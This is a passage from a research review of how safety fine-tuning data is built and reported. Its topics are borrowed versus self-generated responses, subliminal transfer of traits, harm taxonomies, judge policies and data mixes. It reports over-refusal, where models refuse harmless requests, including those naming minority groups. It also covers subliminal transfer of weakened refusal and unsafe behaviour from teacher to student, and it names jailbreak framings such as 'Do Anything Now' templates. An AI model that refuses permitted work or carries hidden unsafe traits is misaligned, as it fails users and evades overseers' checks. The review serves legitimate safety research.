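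In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) compared training a model on another model's responses to harmless prompts with training it on its own. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and added about 5,000 harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. In one version, the responses to the harmless prompts came from SafeChain, a dataset written by DeepSeek-R1. In the other, Qwen3-8B answered nearly the same prompts itself. On the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, a public test made of harmless questions that look harmful, the model refused 15.2% (38 prompts) when trained on the SafeChain responses and 5.2% (13 prompts) when trained on its own. With a second version of the refusal data, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Training on Qwen3-8B's own responses also modestly increased harmful answers.

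Training kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model at every token of these harmless responses, rather than teaching it to copy them. With borrowed text, this meant preserving the model's behaviour partway through passages it would rarely have written, which may be why the borrowed text protected it less. Another possible explanation is that an automated judge had confirmed that Qwen's own responses answered the prompts, while nobody had checked the borrowed ones. López-Ávila and colleagues say their comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

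A dataset is self-generated only in relation to one model. If a team publishes the responses that Qwen3-8B wrote for itself, the data is not self-generated for any Llama model trained on it. A claim that "this dataset makes models safer" may therefore hold for the model that wrote the responses but not for others. Anyone with the dataset and the starting model can partly check whether the data is self-generated by computing the model's perplexity on it, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.55 on safety data it had written itself and 7.35 on a dataset that a larger model had written.

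### Traits that pass through harmless data

So far the responses themselves have differed in ways that a reader could in principle see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning: a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

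1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than it did before.

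The usual explanation is that the teacher and student begin as the same model, so they have the same accidental connections inside the network. Through these connections, the instruction to love cats slightly shifts which numbers the teacher produces. Training the student to produce those numbers therefore also shifts it towards loving cats.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the connections are accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the numbers carried real meaning related to the animal, the noise should have obscured it. Instead, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

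The student doesn't always end up with exactly the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities. In 75% of 900 cases, some other preference rose more in the student than the one the teacher had been given. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". A developer who screens a student only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related one.

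### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix *W*₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

The rank *r* sets how thin the two matrices are, and α (here a chosen constant) scales the update. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, weakened at higher ones and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rank at which it peaked depended on the animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles). They consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA.

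They also found that how often the inherited trait appeared depended on the system prompt. After one round of training under a Qwen model's default system prompt, the student answered "wolf" 50% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%. A safety test that leaves out the system prompt used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

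Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict the claim about LoRA. They produced subliminal learning while training all the weights of Pythia-160M with the simplest standard training algorithm. They also tested whether teacher and student must be the same model by comparing each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same version of Pythia, 97% of students beat every control, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. When the two versions had different starting weights and saw their original training data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of less than one point.

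So the effect requires neither LoRA nor a shared starting point, though a shared starting point makes it far stronger. It is less clear how often the effect occurs in ordinary training. Pythia-160M is tiny, and Nief and colleagues worked with models 25 to 45 times its size. The dispute may matter less for safety research than it seems to, because LoRA is common there. Lee and colleagues and López-Ávila and colleagues both used it.

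### Does refusal pass this way?

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weakened tendency to refuse can spread in the same way as a harmless taste for wolves. They first located a "refusal direction" in the teacher, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Subtracting a multiple of that direction from the teacher's internal activity while it writes makes it refuse less. With this change in place, the teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student that started from the same model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

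| Model | Altered teacher, ASR | Its student, ASR | Control student, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate change | 59% | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, strongest change | 92% | 60% | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, moderate change | 45% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, strongest change | 97% | 33% | 2% |

König and colleagues summarise this as a transfer ratio, which is the student's rise in ASR over the control divided by the teacher's rise over the unaltered teacher. At the strongest setting, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. The Qwen student inherited some of the fault at every setting from a fairly mild one upwards. The Llama student inherited almost none of it until its teacher was badly compromised, and at the strongest setting 19% of that teacher's answers to the safety test were garbled.

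These effects are large for training data with no harmful requests, but it is less certain that they are subliminal. The team discarded only repetitive or failed answers, and a teacher with its refusals suppressed may answer harmless questions in a noticeably different tone. They also didn't try pushing the teacher in a random direction, which would show whether the refusal direction in particular was responsible. All the students shared a starting model with their teacher, so the figures don't apply to a Llama model trained on GPT-4o's answers.

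That experiment used only harmless prompts. The nearest thing to a test on safety responses is in *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that runs experiments on how models work. The system trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to behave unsafely in laboratory settings, collected its responses to prompts about safety, and kept only those that a GPT-4o-based filter judged safe. A student trained on these responses gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student trained on a normal teacher's responses, which had also passed as safe.

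None of these studies used a standard refusal dataset, so the size of the risk for such data is unknown. Some evidence suggests that the risk extends beyond numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that biases can pass through faithful paraphrases in ordinary language. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student model inherited a preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after strict keyword filtering. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered prose.

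The labelling model may matter too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students learned only from their own outputs and a judge's scores, but still picked up the judge's traits. The transfer was not detectable when the judge was built on a different model from the students'. Self-generated pairs ranked by a reward model, the safest kind in Wang and colleagues' experiment, can therefore still carry outside influence.

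### Recording the generator

By the rule for disclosure, the generator belongs in the record whenever the claimed difference is below about 10 points, and the instructions it received belong there even for much larger claims. "Synthetic data" or "GPT-4o responses" is not enough. The harmless responses that Qwen3-8B wrote in the study by López-Ávila and colleagues show what an adequate entry could look like, and what is easily left out:

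| To record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generator and exact version | Qwen3-8B; exact revision not fixed |
| Relation to the trained model | The same model, before safety training |
| System prompt and other instructions | No instruction to refuse |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6; only the most probable tokens, up to a combined 95%; at most 16,384 new tokens |
| Who or what checked the responses | WildGuard, a model that detects refusals |

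The gap in the first row is small for a model with public weights. If a model is available only through an API, the company can change which model the name refers to, so the first row should also include the date of generation. If the generator is not the trained model, the second row should record whether the two share a base model and whether anyone had altered the generator's behaviour before it wrote the data. The evidence on sampling settings is thin, but they take only one line to report, and Nief and colleagues found that the teacher's temperature changed how strongly a trait passed to the student.

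Preference pairs need these entries for each response, plus the person, model or rule that decided which response was better. For example, in the GPT-4o pairs in the first table, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response, the trained model wrote the rejected one, and the ranking was fixed in advance without anyone comparing the two.

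## What counted as harmful

A harm taxonomy lists and defines the categories of requests that count as harmful. Teams use it to decide which requests a model should refuse. Teams with different taxonomies can therefore disagree about which answers are correct, even when they use the same prompts and judge model.

### One request under two taxonomies

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, quote a request that a paid worker wrote for Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data: "what are some cuss words in english?" Suppose one team counts profanity as a harm, so its target response is a refusal. Another team counts abuse aimed at people but not swearing as such, so its target response is a short list of words. The two teams would score the possible answers like this:

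| Model's answer | Profanity is a category | Profanity is not a category |
|---|---|---|
| Lists some swear words | Successful attack | Correct |
| Refuses | Correct | Over-refusal |

A hypothetical test has 90 plainly harmful prompts, 90 plainly harmless ones and 10 about swear words. Both teams' models handle the plain prompts perfectly and follow their own team's rule on the other 10, so each gets a perfect score from the team that built it. But the team that prohibits profanity gives the other model an ASR of 10%, because that model answered 10 of the 100 prompts the team counts as harmful. The team that allows profanity finds that the other model refuses 10% of harmless prompts.

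Published taxonomies differ in a similar way. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) matches its categories to those of two other taxonomies. Its "Offensive language" category corresponds to "Harassment / Profanity" in Aegis, a dataset from Nvidia, and to "Hate" in the list from the industry group MLCommons. Going by the names, a question about swear words fits easily in the Aegis category but hardly at all in the MLCommons one.

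### Lists, definitions and counts

A paper may describe its harm taxonomy by giving the names of the categories, the written definitions used to decide individual cases, or the number of examples in each category. Readers need all three because they can't work out the others from one. Two datasets can both have a category called "Politics" when one counts only election fraud as harmful and the other counts any request to criticise a minister. They can also share every definition when one has 5,000 examples of cybercrime and the other has 50.

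HiveTraceGuard-Pro is a useful case because its developers disclosed a lot but left gaps. It is a guard model, a separate classifier that labels messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Its developers trained it to recognise harmful requests rather than refuse them, but they still had to define harm. Oblakov and colleagues name 14 categories and give the number of training examples in each, from 7,621 for cybercrime down to 31 for Nazi propaganda. They also mention a 15th category without naming it. With 2,948 examples, it would be the fourth largest.

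The category that the paper doesn't name also affects the results. One of the guard's main tests covers 17 topics in equal numbers, including this one, so a seventeenth of the test messages belong to it. On that test, the guard flags 8.2% of harmless messages and misses 4.4% of harmful ones.

The guard reads a written policy before every message. Oblakov and colleagues print that policy with one category blanked out, but they say a file in the public download contains the complete text, so readers can apparently find the category's name and wording there.

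The 15 categories cover only 37,961 of the 192,464 harmful training examples, or about 20%. The rest have no category label. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that what is unsafe within a subject such as politics or religion is "a product decision". But most of their safe and unsafe labels came from earlier datasets, whose makers made that decision according to their own ideas of harm. The corpus is not public, so readers can't check those decisions.

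### A dataset with no written definition

Bai and colleagues gave their workers no definition of "harmless". Chehbouni and colleagues audited the resulting data, using software to sort the workers' prompts into ten groups by similarity. Most groups were about familiar harms such as racism, drugs, violence, theft and invasions of privacy, but the auditors called one group irrelevant. One worker asked how to drug someone at a bar, while others asked what noises dinosaurs made or what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no label for severity, so all of these prompts count equally.

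The auditors then read a random tenth (about 4,200) of the responses that workers had preferred as less harmful. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to understand or produced nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

Writing down categories doesn't remove all disagreement. Two auditors labelled the same 400 responses using the audit's own three categories. Their totals were similar, but their agreement on individual responses was only halfway between chance and perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50). For example, they disagreed about whether a response expressing mild reservations about the Black Lives Matter movement was harmful or acceptable.

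To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models that had had little safety training. They trained one version of each model on the full dataset and another on a copy that left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested both versions on the safe and harmful prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Safe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, filtered | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered |
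|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The team also took XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination and rewrote each one 50 times, once for each identity term. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The pattern roughly follows the training data, where words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the half in which workers tried to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the half in which they asked for help.

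Filtering lowered refusals of safe prompts for nearly all the identity terms, which supports the idea that the models had learned to associate certain groups with harm. The evidence from the standard XSTest prompts is weaker. GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts fell even more than its refusals of safe ones, so the filtered model may simply have refused less overall. The refusal counts also relied on matching phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would count "I'm so sorry I don't understand" as a refusal. The models often produced replies like that because they had learned from so many failed responses.

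Chehbouni and colleagues blame the vague notion of harm for several of the dataset's faults, but they didn't train a model on a version with a clear definition. A clear definition alone probably wouldn't have fixed the uneven refusals, because any sensible definition would include racist abuse, and prompts naming minority groups would still have been common among the harmful examples. The training data also needed harmless prompts about the same groups, just as the data in the dog example needed a question about fleas.

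### Changing the policy that a judge reads

The definition of harm also matters when a judge scores the answers. Zhang's twelve versions of a judge's instructions all defined harm the same way. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, changed both the definition and the wording. They gave five judge models a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, rather than chat replies, and asked whether each record was safe.

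One experiment replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same categories of risk. Where the strict policy had phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", the lenient one had "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". Another experiment reworded a policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. A judge can change its verdict even when it reads the same text twice, so the rate at which that happened was subtracted from the results.

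| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Extra verdicts changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, all but one went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were following the policy. Rewording had a smaller effect that depended on the judge. For GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, it was indistinguishable from ordinary variation between runs. For the other three judges, moving the policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to the front changed an extra 6% to 9% of verdicts. The largest single effect was 10.4%, from restructuring the policy's sentences for Gemini.

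In Weng and colleagues' results, the change of definition altered at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did for every judge. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges react to real changes and to mere rewording "with comparable strength". The results do show that a judge's stability has to be checked on the policy in use, because GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under one base policy and the least steady under another.

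The rates for the strict and lenient policies are probably higher than an ordinary test would give. The records came from ASSEBench, a benchmark in which people labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. The two labels disagree for about 10% of the benchmark, but Weng and colleagues chose a main sample in which they disagree for half the records. The 10% figure is more useful for comparing two claims. It suggests that a stricter definition could raise the share of cases marked unsafe by about ten points, even with perfect judges and the same list of categories. The proportion may be different for chat replies.

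### Does it matter which categories are covered?

A list of categories could also matter because a model might learn to refuse only the kinds of harm in its training data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this idea in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They had a language model sort the safety examples into harm categories using BeaverTails definitions, then either picked examples at random or took equal numbers from each category. The table gives the ASR on SALAD-Bench, a large public test, with confidence intervals from repeated draws.

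| Safety examples | Random | Equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 37.1% ± 4.5 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 13.3% ± 1.9 |
| 350 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 10.7% ± 0.8 |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 |

Compared with random selection, balancing the examples across categories lowered the ASR by four points with 150 examples and by less than two points at every other size, and the intervals overlap at every size. Pham and colleagues call diversity across categories "crucial", which is too strong for these results. Going from 50 to 150 examples lowered the ASR by more than 20 points with either method. A second test, which scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, gave similar results: with 150 examples, the average was 1.48 for random selection and 1.32 for balanced selection, against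 2.37 with no safety data. The team got larger gains by also restricting the examples to clear refusals, but that changes the kind of response as well as the categories.

A random draw from a varied dataset already covers most categories, so this experiment can't show what happens when one is missing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, did leave a category out, but from the data behind a filter rather than from refusal training. Their method is meant for a company that fine-tunes a safe model on a customer's data, some of which may be harmful. They train one reference model on harmful examples and another on useful ones, then score each token *y* in the customer's responses:

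*S*(*y*) = log *p*(*y* | harmful model) − log *p*(*y* | useful model)

A higher score means the token is more typical of harmful text. Fine-tuning excludes the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.

To test whether the filter works on unfamiliar harms, the team trained the harmful reference model without any privacy examples, then added harmful privacy examples to the customer's data. Ordinary fine-tuning on that data gave an ASR of 87.6% on HEx-PHI, a test with 11 categories of harm, and the filter reduced it to 53.0%. On another safety test, the filter reduced the ASR from 94.7% to 77.2%. The filter gave partial protection, but it isn't clear how much of that was against privacy harms, because the HEx-PHI figure averages over many kinds of harm. The team also didn't report results on the same data for a filter trained with the privacy examples. They scored the ASR by keyword matching,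 so the exact rates need some caution.

Research on model internals gives a reason to expect some transfer between categories of harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model relies on to write harmful answers. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on those answers, which estimates how much harder the answers would be to produce if that weight were zero. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 made harmful answers much rarer, even under attacks that normally get past refusals.

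The same thing happened across categories of harm. The team found the weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the altered model on another, such as hate speech. They excluded prompts that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, removing the weights for one kind of harm substantially reduced the other. However, this result concerns how models produce harmful answers and doesn't directly show which examples they need in order to learn to refuse.

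HiveTraceGuard-Pro provides a little evidence to the contrary. Its test includes extremism, copyright infringement and military conflict, none of which has a category in the training data. On each of these topics, the guard wrongly flagged 12.7% to 14.5% of harmless requests, compared with 8.2% of harmless messages across the whole test. The missing categories may explain the difference, but some of the 80% of harmful training examples without a label could well concern these topics.

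Which blatant harms the training data covers probably matters less than how it defines harm for borderline requests. A model that has learned to refuse malware and violence seems likely to have learned something useful about other obvious crimes, but that training doesn't teach it whether to list swear words or criticise a minister. Orgad and colleagues also found that their altered models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, so a change aimed at blatant harms can also affect nearby harmless topics. The comparison between coverage and definitions is tentative because none of these studies trained the same model on the same prompts labelled under two definitions. That experiment would be inexpensive and would measure the effect of a definition directly.

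### Recording the taxonomy

Under the disclosure rule, a paper that claims a difference of less than about ten points should provide its written definitions of harm. If the difference is less than about four points, the paper should also report the number of examples per category, at least when the safety dataset is small. Both thresholds are rough because the ten-point figure comes from agent records and the four-point figure comes from one model.

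The best record of the definitions is the exact text that the labellers or the labelling model read. If there was no such text, the record should note this and describe who made the decisions. If two people labelled the same examples, the record should also include their agreement rate. If the labels come from older datasets, it should list those datasets, since the labels are based on their definitions.

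A few requests listed with their labels would make even a vague definition much clearer. An entry for one category could read: "Profanity, 400 examples. Insults aimed at a person are harmful. Questions about swear words are harmless, so the model should answer 'what are some cuss words in english?'" Ten or twenty such requests, chosen from those the labellers disagreed about most, would let another team check whether it would have labelled them the same way.

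The counts should include uncategorized examples. If a developer has to keep a category secret, it can still report the number of examples in it and the test results with and without it. Another developer could then at least compare results for the categories that both can name.

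## How many harmful and harmless examples, and of what kind

Once a team has decided which requests are harmful, it has to decide how many of them to train on and how many harmless ones to add. Papers usually report this mix as a ratio, which is less informative than it seems because authors divide by different totals and because harmless examples come in several kinds that serve different purposes.

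### Several ratios from one mix

The public dataset WildJailbreak, described in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), separates these kinds unusually clearly. GPT-4 first wrote plain harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. The team had also collected about 5,700 kinds of trick that real users had tried on chatbots, such as adding a fake content warning or telling the model how to begin its reply. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then rewrote both the harmful and the harmless prompts using several of these tricks at a time, so the dataset contains both kinds of request in plain and disguised form.

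Applied to the earlier example of the neighbour's dog, the five kinds of training data in the team's main experiment would look like this:

| Kind | Invented example | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | "How do I kill my neighbour's dog without anyone finding out?" | 50,000 |
| Plain benign | "How do I kill the fleas on my neighbour's dog?" | 50,000 |
| Adversarial harmful | The first question, put to "an AI with no rules" in a film script | 50,000 |
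| Adversarial benign | The flea question, put to the same AI in the same script | 50,000 |
| General | "Write a birthday message for my neighbour" | 300,000 |

Harmful examples make up 20% of this mix. Their ratio to the look-alikes is 1:1, and their ratio to all harmless examples is 1:4. Safety data, which includes both the harmful examples and the look-alikes, makes up 40%. A paper could correctly report any of these four figures as "the ratio". If another team reports "20% safety data" and half of that is look-alikes, only 10% of its examples are harmful, half the share in this mix.

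Naming the dataset also isn't enough to show how many examples of each kind a team used. The full release has about 50,000 plain harmful and 50,000 plain benign examples, but 82,728 adversarial harmful and 78,706 adversarial benign ones. A team that trains on all of it will use about 1.6 adversarial examples for every plain one, whereas the original experiment used equal numbers.

The 100,000 harmful examples contain at most about 50,000 distinct requests, because each adversarial harmful prompt is a rewrite of a plain one and has the same refusal as its response.

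### Removing one kind at a time

WildTeaming removed refusals from the general examples, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them plus different parts of WildJailbreak. Each run made two passes (epochs) through the data. The plain harmful test prompts came from HarmBench and the plain harmless ones from XSTest. The adversarial tests used new prompts disguised with the same collection of tricks.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful, ASR | Plain harmless, refused | Adversarial harmful, ASR | Adversarial harmless, refused |
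|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 8.4% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9% | 6.4% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 10.4% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Both adversarial kinds | 20.8% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

When the team left out the benign examples, the model refused 136 of 250 adversarial harmless prompts, up from 4. On XSTest, the usual test of over-refusal, refusals rose only from 22 to 25 out of 250. A team that measured over-refusal with XSTest alone would have concluded that the benign examples hardly mattered.

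The excess refusals came from the adversarial harmful examples. In the rows with a single kind of safety data, training on these examples led the model to refuse 54.8% of adversarial harmless prompts, while training on plain harmful examples led to almost no such refusals. The model had apparently learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm. The 300,000 general examples didn't prevent this, presumably because few of them looked like an attempt to trick a chatbot. XSTest couldn't reveal the problem because it contains only undisguised questions.

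The model trained only on harmful examples also had the lowest ASR on adversarial harmful prompts, 0.2%, so it would rank first on that measure alone. But on 300 attacks of a different origin, built from "Do Anything Now" templates that users had written to get chatbots to break their rules, its ASR was 36.7%, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on all four kinds of examples. It is unclear why benign examples would help against unfamiliar attacks, but the 0.2% does not indicate general robustness.

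Adversarial examples were also a poor substitute for plain ones. The model trained only on adversarial data complied with 33 of 159 plain harmful prompts, compared with 5 for the full mix. A model that relies on a prompt's disguise to recognize a harmful request may not refuse the same request stated plainly. Plain examples were an even worse substitute for adversarial ones, as training on plain data alone left the ASR on adversarial prompts at 57.5%.

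Those HarmBench figures cover only the benchmark's standard prompts. Adding its copyright requests and its prompts that come with background text changes the two rates to 25.3% and 9.1%, and the gap between the mixes stays about the same size.

### Was the amount of data held constant?

The experiment compares kinds of safety examples, but the paper gives the size of only the full mix, 200,000 examples. If the other runs just dropped the excluded kinds, the model trained on both harmful kinds had half as many safety examples, and the models trained on one kind had a quarter. Some of the differences between models could then come from the number of examples rather than their kind.

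A second set of runs helps to separate the two. The team halved the general data to 150,000 examples and added between 2,000 and 60,000 safety examples, drawn from all four kinds, from the plain kinds or from the adversarial kinds. With 60,000 safety examples in each run, the results were:

| Safety data | Plain harmful, ASR | Adversarial harmful, ASR | Adversarial harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
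| All four kinds | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Both adversarial kinds | 15.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Both plain kinds | 0.6% | 57.0% | 0.8% |

So adversarial data is still weaker against plain requests when the datasets are the same size, though the gap shrinks from about 18 points to 13. More adversarial data doesn't make up for this weakness. A model trained on only 2,000 examples covering all four kinds had an ASR of 6.9% on the plain prompts, less than half the 15.7% of a model trained on 60,000 adversarial examples.

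The team ran no size-matched version without benign examples, so the smaller dataset could explain the most striking result, the rise to 54.4%. That is unlikely, though. Across all the runs that used the four kinds together, from 2,000 safety examples to 200,000, the refusal rate on adversarial harmless prompts stayed between 1.6% and 8.8%, which gives no reason to think that halving the data could push it above 50%.

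### How much harmful data is too much?

Bianchi and colleagues used far less safety data than WildJailbreak contains, with few, if any, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Their headline figure of 3% safety examples is approximate, since it falls between the runs with 500 safety examples (2.4% of the total) and 1,000 (4.8%). The model that was over-cautious about more than half of the XSTest prompts it was given had been trained on 2,000 safety examples (9%). The full WildJailbreak mix was 20% harmful, and the model trained on it refused 8.8% of XSTest's safe prompts.

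The WildJailbreak experiment only weakly supports the suspicion that too few look-alikes were the cause, because removing the benign examples hardly changed its XSTest score. Other differences between the studies could be responsible, and nobody has varied them one at a time. Bianchi and colleagues used a narrower collection of general instructions and trained for up to four epochs with LoRA, while the WildTeaming researchers trained for two. The two teams also used different numbers of XSTest prompts and judged the replies differently.

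In another experiment, benign examples had a large effect on XSTest scores. Zhang and colleagues trained their reasoning model on 1,000 responses to harmful prompts, with and without the 100 benign examples, and repeated the comparison with three styles of written reasoning.

| | Average ASR | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without benign examples | 1.3–2.0% | Up to 54.7% |
| With 100 benign examples | 4.0–7.3% | 6.7–12.0% |

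One hundred examples were enough to cut refusals from as many as 82 of 150 prompts to between 10 and 18. They also seem to have slightly increased the number of successful attacks, from 2 or 3 out of 150 to between 6 and 11.

The contrast with WildJailbreak probably comes from the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues added no general instructions, so without the 100 benign prompts, every training example was a refusal. The training data for the WildTeaming models always included at least 150,000 ordinary requests. "No benign examples" therefore describes a much more extreme dataset in Zhang and colleagues' study than in WildTeaming.

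The figure of 100 also calls for caution, because the benign training prompts and the test prompts both came from XSTest. The team trained on 100 of its safe prompts and tested on the other 150, which belong to the same few families, such as harmless uses of the word "kill". A hundred examples from a different source might help less. The harmful training prompts were all adversarial, made by combining 200 questions with 20 jailbreak templates, while the benign ones were plain. Going by the WildJailbreak results, a model trained this way could still refuse many harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, and XSTest would not show it.

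### The share of general data

Menezes and colleagues found out about mixing ratios by accident. While training their Portuguese model, they increased the number of harmful requests from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them, but left the number of general examples at 200. The general share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. They then repaired the mix in two steps:

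| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers to harmless requests | General examples | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| 3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| 4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

In version 3, the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. For version 4, the team added helpful answers and repeated the best examples about crises, so some of the 280 examples are duplicates.

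Menezes and colleagues then isolated the effect of general data by raising its share from 10% to 60% in six separate training runs, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed. Over-refusal fell from 11 of 34 prompts at 10% general data to 3 at 40% and 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The model failed on none of the 16 harmful prompts at shares up to 30%, and on one or two at higher shares. They recommend 40% but call the results exploratory.

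The fall from 11 refusals to 2 is about three standard errors, so it is probably a real effect. The rise at 60% is only two prompts, and variation between runs could explain it. Version 4, which had 48.3% general data and nearly the same ingredients as the runs at 40% and 50%, refused 4 prompts on the same test, as many as the run at 60%. There may therefore be no best proportion in this range, and more general data may just stop helping beyond some level.

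Raising the share of general data also increased the total amount of data and training. With the other examples fixed, going from 10% to 60% means going from about 200 general examples to about 2,700. The whole dataset grew from roughly 2,000 examples to 4,500, and the amount of training also more than doubled, since each run made the same number of passes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a larger share of general data from the effects of more general data or longer training.

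### Protecting a model that is already safe

Some teams add safety data for a different reason, to preserve a chatbot's existing refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning the chatbot on a task such as solving maths problems can weaken these refusals, even if the task data is harmless. The usual remedy is to mix in some safety examples.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write its own safety prompts and responses for this purpose. They fixed the total number of examples, *N*, and took *rN* from the safety data and (1 − *r*)*N* from the task data. In effect, training then minimises

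(loss on the task data) + λ (loss on the safety data), where λ = *r*/(1 − *r*)

The safety data has a weight λ of about 0.11 when *r* = 10% and about 0.43 when *r* = 30%. Fang and colleagues also give a theoretical upper limit on how much safety the model can lose, and one part of this limit shrinks as λ grows. By that reasoning, more safety data should help, or at least do no harm.

In the experiments, though, raising the share of safety data above 10% made harmful answers more common. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak's test prompts was 0.86% with 10% safety data and 8.07% with 30%. On a harder maths dataset, the rate rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. In most of their tests, the rate fell and then rose as the share of safety data grew. They repeated each experiment three times, so chance is a weaker explanation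 here than in the Portuguese study.

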